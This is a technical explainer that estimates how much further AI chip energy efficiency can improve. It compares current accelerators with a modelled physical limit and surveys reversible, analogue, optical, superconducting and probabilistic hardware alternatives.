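| Quantity | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 10⁻¹⁸ J | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance | 0.2 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm | 0.63 pF/cm |
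| Wire length | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Wires per operation | 30 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | 0.245 V |

With these midpoints,

transistors: 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300 ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

wires: 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ farads per metre × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ metres × 300 × 0.06 volts² ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules

The total is 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, or about 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

Ho and colleagues instead drew many random values from each range and averaged the logarithms of the results, which gives 4.7 × 10¹⁵, about half as much. The result is lower because the larger of the two energies dominates their sum. Suppose transistors and wires have the same midpoint energy. In half of the draws, the transistors use four times that energy and the wires a quarter of it, and in the other half the reverse. Each kind of energy still has the same geometric average, but the total is always 4.25 times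 the midpoint energy instead of twice. Ho and colleagues also let capacitance, wire length and voltage rise and fall together in some draws and move in opposite directions in others, since nobody knows how the three are related. This spreads the wire energies further, which lowers the result more.

The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

### Headroom over current chips

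To compare this 4-bit limit with the H100's FP16 rate, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation would then take 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which puts the FP16 limit at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10¹², so the limit is 207 times higher. One standard deviation either way gives roughly the 50- to 1,000-fold range in their summary.

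The comparison in effect assumes that the H100 can perform 2.3 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, 16 times its 16-bit figure, although it has no FP4 units. Real chips have not achieved a 16-fold gain from FP4. Blackwell is only four times as fast in FP4 as in 16-bit formats, and Rubin is almost nine times as fast.

A chip that computes in FP4 is a fairer baseline. The planned B0 version of OpenAI's Jalapeño peaks at 1.9 × 10¹³ FP4 operations per joule, and the limit is about 245 times higher. Shan and colleagues rank Jalapeño's peak operations per watt highest among the accelerators they compared, about level with Rubin at its lower power setting.

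The table scales the limit in the same way for each format.

| Chip and format | Operations per joule | Limit in that format | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207 |
| H100, FP8 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 415 |
| Blackwell, FP4, 1,200 W | 8.3 × 10¹² | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 570 |
| Rubin, FP8, 2,300 W | 7.6 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 155 |
| Rubin, FP4, 2,300 W | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 310 |
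| Jalapeño B0, FP4 (planned) | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 245 |

The remaining headroom for efficiency gains seems to have grown from 207-fold for a 2022 chip to 245-fold for a 2026 chip, even though chips improved in those four years. This is because the 2023 comparison already included the expected gain from lower-precision numbers.

Even the pessimistic end of the range would allow far more computing than today. Ho and colleagues calculate that a year of the world's primary energy use, about 5 × 10²⁰ joules, would power roughly 10³⁵ 16-bit operations at the central estimate, ten billion times as many as were used to train GPT-4. The limit would also set a minimum price for computing. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would buy about 10²² 16-bit operations, however cheap the chips became.

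### What chipmakers would have to change

We can also use the formula for wire energy to see where such a large gain would have to come from. If all of Jalapeño's power went into charging wires at 0.75 volts, with today's capacitance and the 240-nanometre length estimated for the H100, each FP4 operation would charge the equivalent of about 1,900 wires.

| Quantity | Jalapeño | Midpoint of the model | Energy falls by a factor of |
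|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage | 0.75 V | 0.245 V | 9.4 |
| Wires per operation | 1,900 | 300 | 6.4 |
| Wire length | 240 nm | 49 nm | 4.9 |
| Capacitance | 2 pF/cm | 0.63 pF/cm | 3.2 |

Together, these factors cut wire energy about 940-fold. Adding the transistor energy at the midpoint lowers the overall gain to 486-fold, which matches the simple calculation of 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

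The assumed voltage of 0.245 volts contributes most, and it is also doubtful. The experimental Intel processor and the NVIDIA research chip described earlier ran at less than a tenth of their full speed at about 0.45 volts, and a chip at 0.245 volts would probably be even slower.

The wire length is based on gates about 10 nanometres apart, while the roadmap projects a spacing of 38 nanometres in 2037. The capacitance would have to fall by nearly as much as it would if a vacuum replaced all the insulation.

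The number of wires depends more on design than on physics. Reaching 300 would require removing most of the control circuits. The count of 300 also covers only a multiplier, not the circuits that add up the products.

Here is what happens to the simple calculation when one assumption changes at a time, and then several together. Headroom is relative to Jalapeño.

| Assumption | Operations per joule | Headroom |
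|---|---|---|
| All midpoints | 9.3 × 10¹⁵ | 486 |
| Energy per switch of at least 61 *kT* | 4.8 × 10¹⁵ | 250 |
| Capacitance stays as it is today | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 230 |
| Wires of 190 nm | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 195 |
| 0.5 volts | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 185 |
| 3,000 switches and wires | 9.3 × 10¹⁴ | 49 |
| Today's capacitance, 190 nm and 0.5 volts | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ | 18 |
| The same, with 3,000 switches and wires | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 1.8 |

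The row for 61 *kT* is slightly pessimistic, because the charge on the attached wire also helps to hold a signal steady. Only the change to overhead reduces the headroom much on its own. But changing capacitance, length and voltage together cuts it to 18-fold, using values that the industry already regards as realistic. A gain of 200-fold or more from conventional chips would require engineers to beat the roadmap in several ways at once.

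### The missing memory traffic

The only wires Ho and colleagues count are the short ones inside the arithmetic units. At their limit, a 4-bit operation takes about 0.2 femtojoules. Sending one bit one millimetre, even at 0.245 volts, would take as much energy as 28 such operations if the wire's capacitance stayed at today's level. Fetching one 4-bit weight from HBM, at today's 5 picojoules a bit, would take as much energy as 94,000 operations.

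In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model serving 190 requests at once, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic each took about 0.0074 joules per token. Making the arithmetic 245 times as efficient would only halve the total energy per token. The chip would have to serve about 46,000 requests at once for the two to be equal again.

The estimate is therefore an upper limit on the energy efficiency of arithmetic, and a system built with current kinds of memory would gain much less. Memory will improve too, but nobody has published a comparable estimate of its limit.

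### Feynman, Frank and the industry roadmap

In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers could in theory become 10¹¹ times as efficient as they were then. According to Koomey and colleagues, efficiency had improved by a factor of 4 × 10⁴ by 2009, which left a factor of 2.5 million still to gain. If efficiency then doubled every 2.6 years, a factor of about 27,000 remained in 2026. This is roughly a hundred times the remaining improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate, but it applies to computers in general, not AI chips specifically. Feynman's estimate also concerns what physics permits, whereas Ho and colleagues tried to describe something a chip factory might make.

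Twenty years later, Frank was far more pessimistic. The smallest logic signals in 2005 had an energy of about 10⁴ *kT*, and Frank assumed that signals below 100 *kT* would be unreliable. If efficiency doubled every 1.5 years, the remaining 100-fold improvement would take ten years, so individual devices would stop improving by about 2015.

Improvement had not stopped by 2023. Using the industry's 2022 roadmap, *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) found a factor of about two left in planned improvements up to 2037, and perhaps another factor of four before thermal noise became a problem. If the 2005 and 2023 figures are comparable, the headroom shrank from a factor of 100 to a factor of 8 in 18 years, so signal energy halved about every five years. That is close to the pace implied by TSMC's figures for N7 to A14. Frank's error in 2005 was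 mainly in the rate of improvement.

Frank and Edwards's factor of eight is far below the estimate of over 200 because the two describe different circuits. On the roadmap, the energy of a typical logic signal levels off around 2030 at 0.2 femtojoules, or about 48,000 *kT*. A real logic gate has to drive several other gates through wires, and its own parts have unwanted capacitance. Together, these raise the energy to 30 to 40 times that of the bare transistor channels. In the model by Ho and colleagues, one switch and its wire take 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at the midpoints, about 560 times less than the roadmap's signal. The bottom row of the table above, with its 1.8-fold headroom, shows that their model can produce a similarly pessimistic result if its inputs are similar to the roadmap's.

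The roadmap's figure is not a hard limit either, because it assumes normal operating voltages. In preliminary calculations, Frank and Edwards found that conventional circuits could do up to about 25 times as much work at the same power if designers were free to lower the voltage. The largest gains came at very low power per chip, where the circuits run slowly.

Better devices account for only part of past progress. Between 1997 and 2022, the efficiency of leading American supercomputers rose about 42,000-fold, and Frank and Edwards attribute a factor of 200 to devices and a factor of 208 to architecture. AI chips may have less architectural progress left, since designers have already achieved most of the gains from lower-precision numbers and matrix instructions.

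If devices improve only twofold by 2037 while transistors become much denser, heat becomes the obstacle. The roadmap's planned 14.6-fold increase in computing per unit of area would require about eight times the power density. A 700-watt chip would draw 5,600 watts at the same size.

### The argument on LessWrong

Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that GPUs are only one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit, and probably closer to one. Cannell modelled a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each using a minimum amount of energy to copy the bit from the tile before it. At one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) per tile, the model predicts about 100 femtojoules per bit for each millimetre of wire, or about 10 for less reliable signals at 0.1 volts. Real wires use about 100 femtojoules.

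The post drew enough technical criticism that another user organised a prize contest to check it. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, objected that a wire does not work like a row of tiles. When a circuit raises the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire over 0.1 nanoseconds, the voltage rises along the whole wire at almost the same time. No part copies a bit from another, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply to each part, and only the wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance matter.

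*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* also reports a counterexample from another winner, writing as spxtr. A 100-metre coaxial cable loses 906 milliwatts of a one-watt signal to heat. In theory it can carry about 160 billion bits a second, so it dissipates roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure. Spxtr concluded that the 10 to 100 femtojoules typical of chips come from engineering constraints. The organiser, who had given a talk on Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of it and now thinks the tile model is probably invalid.

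The user DaemonicSigil objected more broadly in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, and that a computer need not discard a signal's energy when it erases a bit. Cannell replied that the claim had only ever been about conventional computers, which do discard that energy, and agreed to say so more clearly.

The critics were right about the physics, but their counterexample, a thick coaxial cable, can't fit between two transistors, so it doesn't show how much on-chip wires can improve. For on-chip wires, the capacitance formula is a better guide than Cannell's tile model. Both give 100 femtojoules per millimetre at 1 volt. At 0.1 volts the formula gives 1 femtojoule per millimetre and the tile model gives 10, because the energy falls with the square of the voltage, while the tile model treats it as proportional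 to the voltage. The tile model therefore understates how much energy lower voltages could save, if transistors can work at them.

Cannell also assumed that about half of a GPU's transistors switch on each tick, while Ho and colleagues assumed a tenth. For the H100, the energy per switch is therefore about 10⁻¹⁷ joules on Cannell's assumption and 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules on Ho and colleagues'. Cannell suggests that a minimal transistor might need ten minimal wire segments, so at one electronvolt each the floor would be about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. The H100 would then be 5 times above the floor on Cannell's switching assumption and 27 times above it on Ho and colleagues'. Measuring what fraction of its transistors a busy GPU switches on each tick could settle much of the dispute.

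### Years to the limit

If efficiency grows by a fraction *r* each year, using up a headroom of *H* takes

years = ln *H* ÷ ln(1 + *r*)

The table applies this to three growth rates from earlier sections: Epoch AI's trend for AI chips (40%), the growth in 16-bit efficiency from the V100 to the B200 (27%), and the gains from TSMC's manufacturing processes alone (15%).

| Headroom | At 40% a year | At 27% a year | At 15% a year |
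|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (roadmap) | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
| 18 (realistic wires and voltage) | 9 years | 12 years | 21 years |
| 50 (low estimate) | 12 years | 16 years | 28 years |
| 207 (central, over the H100) | 16 years | 22 years | 38 years |
| 245 (central, over Jalapeño) | 16 years | 23 years | 39 years |
| 1,000 (high estimate) | 21 years | 29 years | 49 years |

The end date also depends on the starting date. Sixteen years from the H100's announcement in 2022 is 2038, while 16 years from Jalapeño's planned volume production in 2027 is 2043. The second date is better to use because the first relies on the 16-fold credit for smaller numbers.

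If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, a tenfold error in the estimated headroom moves the date of reaching the limit by only about seven years. An error in the growth rate can matter more, because slowing from 40% to 15% a year delays that date by 23 years under the central estimate of headroom.

Efficiency gains are likely to slow well before chips reach the limit. The 40% trend includes gains from tensor cores and smaller number formats that designers can't repeat in full. Frank's 2005 forecast projected a past rate all the way to a physical limit in 2015, but progress on devices slowed as the easy voltage reductions ran out, and some headroom remained after that date. A forecaster could reasonably use 40% a year for the next few years and roughly 15 to 27% after that. Ten years at 40% followed by 20% would put the 245-fold gain about 22 years away, in the late 2040s, if engineers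 can reach it at all.

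## Reversible, analogue and optical alternatives

The limit estimated by Ho and colleagues applies to conventional circuits, which turn every signal's energy into heat, keep every bit reliable and fetch weights from a separate memory. Engineers are working on hardware that lacks one or more of these features. In theory, some of it could be much more efficient than the conventional limit allows, but the savings measured so far are small or come from very small systems.

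### Charging wires slowly

A conventional gate loses ½*CV*² because it connects a wire at zero volts directly to a supply at *V*. An adiabatic circuit raises the supply gradually instead, so that the wire's voltage follows close behind. If the supply takes a time *T* to reach *V*, the charge *CV* flows as a steady current *CV*/*T*. In a path with resistance *R*, that current produces heat of

(*CV*/*T*)² × *R* × *T* = (*RC*/*T*) × *CV*²

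When the supply falls, the charge flows back into it. This rising and falling supply also sets the pace of the circuit, so engineers call it a power-clock.

Abruptly charging a one-femtofarad wire to 0.75 volts loses 0.28 femtojoules. With an assumed resistance of 10,000 ohms, the wire's *RC* is 10 picoseconds, and charging it gradually over a nanosecond loses 0.0056 femtojoules, or 50 times less. But the circuit has to raise the supply voltage, hold it, lower it and wait, which takes four nanoseconds if each phase lasts one. It would therefore run at 250 MHz, compared with 1.83 GHz for the H100.

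Slowing down helps only up to a point. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss in a real circuit as

energy per cycle ≈ (*RC*/*T*) × *CV*² + fixed loss + leakage power × *T*

The fixed loss arises partly because a transistor stops conducting when the power-clock falls below its threshold, which leaves some charge on the wire. Apart from this fixed loss, the loss is lowest when the first and last terms are equal. If the wire's transistors leak one nanowatt, the best ramp in the example lasts about 2.4 nanoseconds, and the loss is about one-sixtieth of the conventional loss.

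To send the charge back, the gate also needs an open path to the wire, and its inputs determine which paths are open. If the inputs have already changed, the circuit can only discharge the wire abruptly. Designers therefore use reversible logic, in which the circuit keeps its inputs or can recompute them from its outputs. As Thornton points out, erasing a bit carelessly in such a circuit dissipates a full switching energy, about a million times the Landauer limit, so reversibility matters long before chips get near that limit. The simplest way to undo a calculation doubles its running time. In 1989 Charles Bennett of IBM found a much faster way that uses slightly more memory, according to Quanta Magazine (2025).

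Halving the clock speed halves the energy per operation and so quarters the power. Two half-speed chips then do the work of one full-speed chip with half the total power. FirstPrinciples describes this approach as well suited to AI because AI calculations run in parallel. Cutting power tenfold for the same work takes ten times as many chips. This is expensive when chips cost far more than their electricity, although cooler chips could be stacked closely.

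### From simulations to Ice River

Michael Frank's group at Sandia National Laboratories has projected some of the largest savings. In the group's article *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, simulated adiabatic circuits lost as little as 2 attojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules) per transistor per cycle, about 5,000 times less than conventional ones. The group expected to save over 99% even after allowing for the extra circuits. But the simulation used an old 350 nm process that runs at 3.3 volts, so the conventional circuit wasted an unusually large amount of energy. The group also made a small test chip on a 180 nm process, with a 720-stage shift register, which passes bits along a chain. The article reports no energy measurements for the chip.

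For future processes, Frank and Edwards projected gains of up to about 400-fold, before counting the extra circuits. The gains are largest when a chip uses very little power per unit area. At standard voltages, the largest projected gain was 21-fold, at 0.18 watts per square centimetre, whereas the H100 draws about 86 watts per square centimetre. Because an adiabatic circuit's power rises with the square of its speed, its advantage shrinks with the square root of power density. Extrapolated to the H100's density, the 21-fold gain would almost disappear.

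Frank now works at Vaire, a London startup that tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* adds that it uses a 22 nm process, runs at 500 MHz and has its power-clock on board. The chip achieved an energy recovery factor of 1.77 with a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 with an adder, against a simulated value of 2. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy in the signals divided by the energy lost per cycle. A circuit with a factor of *R* therefore recovers 1 − 1/*R* of its signal energy, which is 44% for the capacitors and 29% for the adder.

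The 30% figure in Science News is probably the adder's 29%. If so, the baseline is the same circuit driven abruptly, and a well-designed ordinary adder might use less energy than this circuit does in either mode. According to eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, said the company had kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that the second chip would aim for competitive power, performance and area.

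Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, simulated adiabatic gates on a TSMC process. The simplest gate used 5.2 times less energy than its conventional equivalent at 100 MHz, and a circuit that compares two 4-bit numbers used about half as much energy as the conventional version. Both comparisons assume that the conventional gates switch in every cycle. An adiabatic gate charges one of its two complementary outputs in every cycle even when its bit stays the same, but a conventional gate does not. If the conventional gates switched in only a tenth of cycles, as Ho and colleagues assume for typical chips, the simplest adiabatic gate would use almost twice as much energy as its conventional equivalent. Busy arithmetic units switch more often than that, so they suit adiabatic logic better.

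The simulated savings also leave out the energy used by the power-clock. At 0.9 volts and 3 GHz, the oscillator that Łukowski and colleagues designed uses 1.3 milliwatts before it drives anything. That is about 0.4 femtojoules per gate per cycle when shared among the 1,024 gates it can drive without much distortion. The simplest gate uses about 0.1 femtojoules at its best combination of speed and energy.

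In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) considers storing the recovered energy between cycles the main obstacle. About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips, many of which worked, but none became a commercial product. The energy is usually held in an inductor, a coil or winding wire that stores energy while current flows through it. An oscillator with quality factor *Q* loses about 2π/*Q* of its energy per cycle, so the inductors that Łukowski and colleagues assumed, with a *Q* of 20, would lose roughly 30%. Superconducting inductors lose far less, but DeBenedictis estimates that converting NVIDIA's B200 would take hundreds of layers of them. The paper proposes starting with the small, cold chips that control quantum computers.

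Design software is also scarce. Thornton's RENESIS converts an ordinary netlist into an adiabatic circuit and optimises it for low energy use. Its extra optimisation steps improved 15 of 19 test circuits, with a median energy 9% below the tool's default result. Thornton expects adiabatic circuits to handle repetitive arithmetic under the control of conventional logic, but does not expect general-purpose adiabatic processors.

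Vaire's goals go far beyond these measurements. FirstPrinciples reports that the company plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. eeNews Europe's *Vaire co founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing* says the company aims to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as efficient as today's. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still has "a challenge ahead."

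### Multiplying inside the memory

Analogue in-memory computing drops the assumption that weights have to travel to the arithmetic units. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance *G*, which is how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows of a grid of cells. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current *GV*, which is the product of its weight and its input. The currents from all the cells in a column run into one wire and add up:

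*I* = *G*₁*V*₁ + *G*₂*V*₂ + … + *Gₙ**Vₙ*

A 256-by-256 grid of cells does 65,536 multiply-adds at once without moving any weights. Cells can't have negative conductance, so designers usually represent each signed weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells.

The rest of the chip is digital, so an analogue grid needs converters to turn inputs into voltages and column currents back into numbers. If each output conversion takes one picojoule, an assumed but plausible figure, it adds about 4 femtojoules to each multiply-add in a column of 256 cells and about 62 in a column of 16. Larger grids therefore use less conversion energy per multiply-add. However, they also add up more products, so each result needs more digits, and the resistance of their wires distorts the sums.

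Extra digits are expensive because of thermal noise. The random voltage on a capacitor *C* is about √(*kT*/*C*). To tell 2*ᵇ* levels apart, the spacing *V*/2*ᵇ* has to exceed that noise, so

*CV*² > 4*ᵇ* × *kT*

In analogue hardware, four bits of precision need at least 256 *kT*, about 1 attojoule, and eight bits need at least 65,536 *kT*, about 270 attojoules. Practical circuits need more to keep errors rare. Each extra bit quadruples the minimum energy, whereas a digital adder needs only a little more circuitry per bit. Analogue hardware is therefore best suited to low precision, where digital chips have also improved most.

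Xu, Banerjee and Gupta warn in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) that converters, calibration and imperfect cells can cancel the energy saving from analogue computing. Attention is a particular problem because it multiplies by the key-value cache, which changes with every token, instead of by fixed weights. A 70-billion-parameter model would also fill more than a million 256 × 256 grids of cells, even with one cell per weight.

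In 2023 Le Gallo and colleagues reported in *Nature Electronics* that a 14 nm IBM chip with 64 analogue cores did up to 9.76 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. Rubin reaches 7.6 trillion in FP8 on a much newer process, which gives an idea of the advantage analogue chips still have. The IBM figure covers matrix multiplication on the chip, not a complete server running a language model.

More recent experiments have improved precision. In 2025 Zuo, Sun and colleagues at Peking University used resistive memory chips to invert 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision by repeatedly correcting a rough analogue answer. They estimate that the method could be 100 times as energy-efficient as digital processors at equal precision. That figure is a benchmark projection, however, and inverting small matrices is very different from running a language model.

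EnCharge AI, a startup, is closer to selling a product. In 2025 it announced a laptop accelerator that adds charges on capacitors instead of currents through resistive cells, which makes the sums more accurate. The company's specification is over 200 trillion operations a second on 8.25 watts, or about 24 trillion per joule, but this does not show how much energy the accelerator would use to run a large model.

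### Computing with light

In an optical processor, one component sets the brightness of a beam to represent an input, and another lets through a fraction of the light to represent a weight. The light that emerges is proportional to the input multiplied by the weight. A detector adds up the light from several beams. The beams do not have to charge a wire along their route, which avoids most of the ½*CV*² energy needed to send electrical signals over a distance.

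However, beams of light normally pass through each other without interacting, and storing light is difficult. Optical processors therefore use electronics for memory and most steps other than matrix multiplication. They need converters for every input and output, as analogue memory does, plus lasers, modulators and detectors. The optical part must be large to spread the energy these devices use over many multiplications, but optical components are micrometres across and take up thousands of times the area of a transistor.

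In 2025 Ahmed and colleagues at the American company Lightmatter described in *Nature* a processor that ran full-sized neural networks, including the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT. It did 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format with shared scales, using 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, which is less efficient than the H100's 1.4 trillion in FP16, though the processor's accuracy was impressive. Lightmatter's commercial products are optical links between chips.

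In 2025 Microsoft demonstrated an analogue optical computer that passes light and electrical signals around a loop until they settle on an answer, which avoids converting them to digital form on every pass. The prototype classified small images and solved small optimisation problems. Kalinin and colleagues projected that a larger version could do about 500 trillion operations per joule, or 2 femtojoules each, but they had not built one.

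### Superconducting and probabilistic hardware

Superconductors carry current without resistance, but most must be kept extremely cold. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a memory bit stored in a tiny whirlpool of superconducting current. At −269°C, switching the bit takes an estimated five times the minimum energy that physics permits. If that minimum is the Landauer limit at the bit's own temperature, each switch takes about 2 × 10⁻²² joules.

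Zettaflops, DeBenedictis's company, gives an example in which refrigeration at about this temperature multiplies energy use by 1,000. Each switch would then use 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 70 times the Landauer limit at room temperature, and the claimed million-fold advantage over current chips would fall to about a thousandfold. The estimate is for a single bit, and a working computer would also need circuits to read the bits and cables to carry data out of the refrigerator.

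Probabilistic, or thermodynamic, hardware doesn't need every bit to be reliable. Its circuits let thermal noise flip bits at random, with adjustable probabilities, and use the results as samples. This suits models that generate images by gradually refining random noise, since an ordinary chip uses energy to produce random numbers from precise arithmetic. In 2025 the startup Extropic estimated, from a model of the system, that such a design could match a GPU on a simple benchmark of small black-and-white pictures of clothes with about one ten-thousandth of the energy.

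Signaloid uses conventional digital circuits to calculate with whole probability distributions, which can replace thousands of repeated random trials. It announced in June 2026 that it had taped out a chip at TSMC, with samples due in the third quarter. The company projects up to 1,000 times better performance per watt on certain robotics and other physical tasks, compared with a method that needs many trials. A language model's matrix multiplications don't rely on repeated random trials, so the projection is little evidence of how efficiently the chip would run them.

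### The target of 1 to 100 femtojoules

In the perspective article *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), from Sandia and the University of Tennessee, propose a goal of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for all such hardware. They put current accelerators at 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for the whole system. The target is 100 to 10,000 times lower than the bottom of that range.

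Current chips already meet the target by the peak figures in earlier sections. Jalapeño's B0 version needs about 52 femtojoules per FP4 operation, Rubin about 66, and NVIDIA's small research chip about 10 in a favourable test. Jalapeño's figure would rise to about 130 femtojoules, just above the target range, if it included the rest of the system and Epoch AI's allowance for cooling and power losses.

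However, CoreWeave's fastest test of Rubin on a real model used 10.4 joules per output token, or about 16 picojoules for each operation on that token and its accompanying input. That is within the range Mamaluy and colleagues give for today's systems, and 160 times the upper end of their target. Making only the arithmetic more efficient would barely narrow that gap.

Mamaluy and colleagues favour an analogue cell with two transistors and one capacitor, which replaces the thousands of switching events in a digital multiply-add with a few movements of charge. They place it within the target range at the device level. Reaching that range in practice would require transistors designed for smooth, predictable responses instead of clean on and off states. They propose finding such designs by simulating the physics from first principles, but do not report a working accelerator.

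### What the brain can test

The brain runs on about 20 watts, keeps its memory next to its processing and tolerates noise, so it might show what unconventional hardware can do. Frank and Edwards assumed 100 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, firing 0.7 times a second. That makes 700 trillion synaptic events a second, each using 28.6 femtojoules. If one event is worth one 4-bit operation, Jalapeño at its peak is within a factor of two of the brain's energy efficiency.

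Their slide gives 253 femtojoules for an FP8 operation on the H100, about nine times the brain's figure. But the 700 watts and 3.96 × 10¹⁵ operations a second listed beside it work out to 177 femtojoules. That speed assumes sparsity. Without it, the H100 needs 354 femtojoules per operation, 12 times the brain's figure.

These corrections are tiny compared with the uncertainty about what counts as an operation in the brain. One synaptic event might be worth much more than a multiplication, or much of the brain's activity might be unnecessary for the task. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a research funder, estimated that matching the brain's abilities takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. At 20 watts, that is between 2 picojoules and 0.2 femtojoules per operation. The brain could therefore be anywhere from about 40 times less efficient than Jalapeño to 260 times more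 efficient. The second figure is close to the 245-fold headroom calculated for conventional chips, but the range is too wide for this agreement to support the estimate.

### How close the alternatives are to production

| Technology | Notable result from 2025 or 2026 | Energy counted | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Adder recovered 29% of its signal energy | Logic and on-chip power-clock | Test chip |
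| Analogue in-memory | Inverted 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision | Saving estimated, not measured | Experimental chips; EnCharge has announced a laptop card |
| Optical | Ran ResNet and BERT at 0.8 trillion operations per joule | Processor's electricity and light | Prototype |
| Superconducting | One memory bit at an estimated five times the minimum | Bit only, without refrigeration | Laboratory device |
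| Probabilistic | Simulated 10,000-fold saving on small images | Modelled system | Early prototypes |

None of these results includes the energy of a data centre running a large language model. Reversible logic and capacitor-based analogue chips can use ordinary transistors, so they don't need a new manufacturing process, but they still have to compete with digital chips that improve every year. Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* describes Vaire's early silicon as a proof of concept, not a commercial deployment.

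If one of these technologies had a nearly final design in 2028 and then took as long to reach volume production as new transistor structures have, it would do so between 2033 and 2036. A laptop accelerator could arrive sooner, but replacing GPUs in data centres would require software, memory and factory capacity on a much larger scale.
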